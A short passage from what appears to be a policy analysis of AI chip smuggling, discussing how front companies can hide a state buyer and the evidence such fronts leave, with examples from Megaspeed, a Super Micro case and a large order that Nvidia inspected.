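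A company is more likely to serve as a front for a state, which would cover the losses. Large chip orders look normal when they come from a cloud provider, and a record of chip owners would list the company rather than the government. Megaspeed's unclear ownership shows how hard it can be to identify the real buyer, whether or not any state was involved.

A front also leaves evidence that a purely military project might avoid, such as accounts, customs forms and dealings with commercial suppliers, and its purchases have to make sense for its business. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors noted that the company receiving the servers did not have the capacity to store or use so many. A site visit may not expose the front if the visitors are checking something else. One smuggler's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch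 AI still counts those 2,400 chips as diverted to China.
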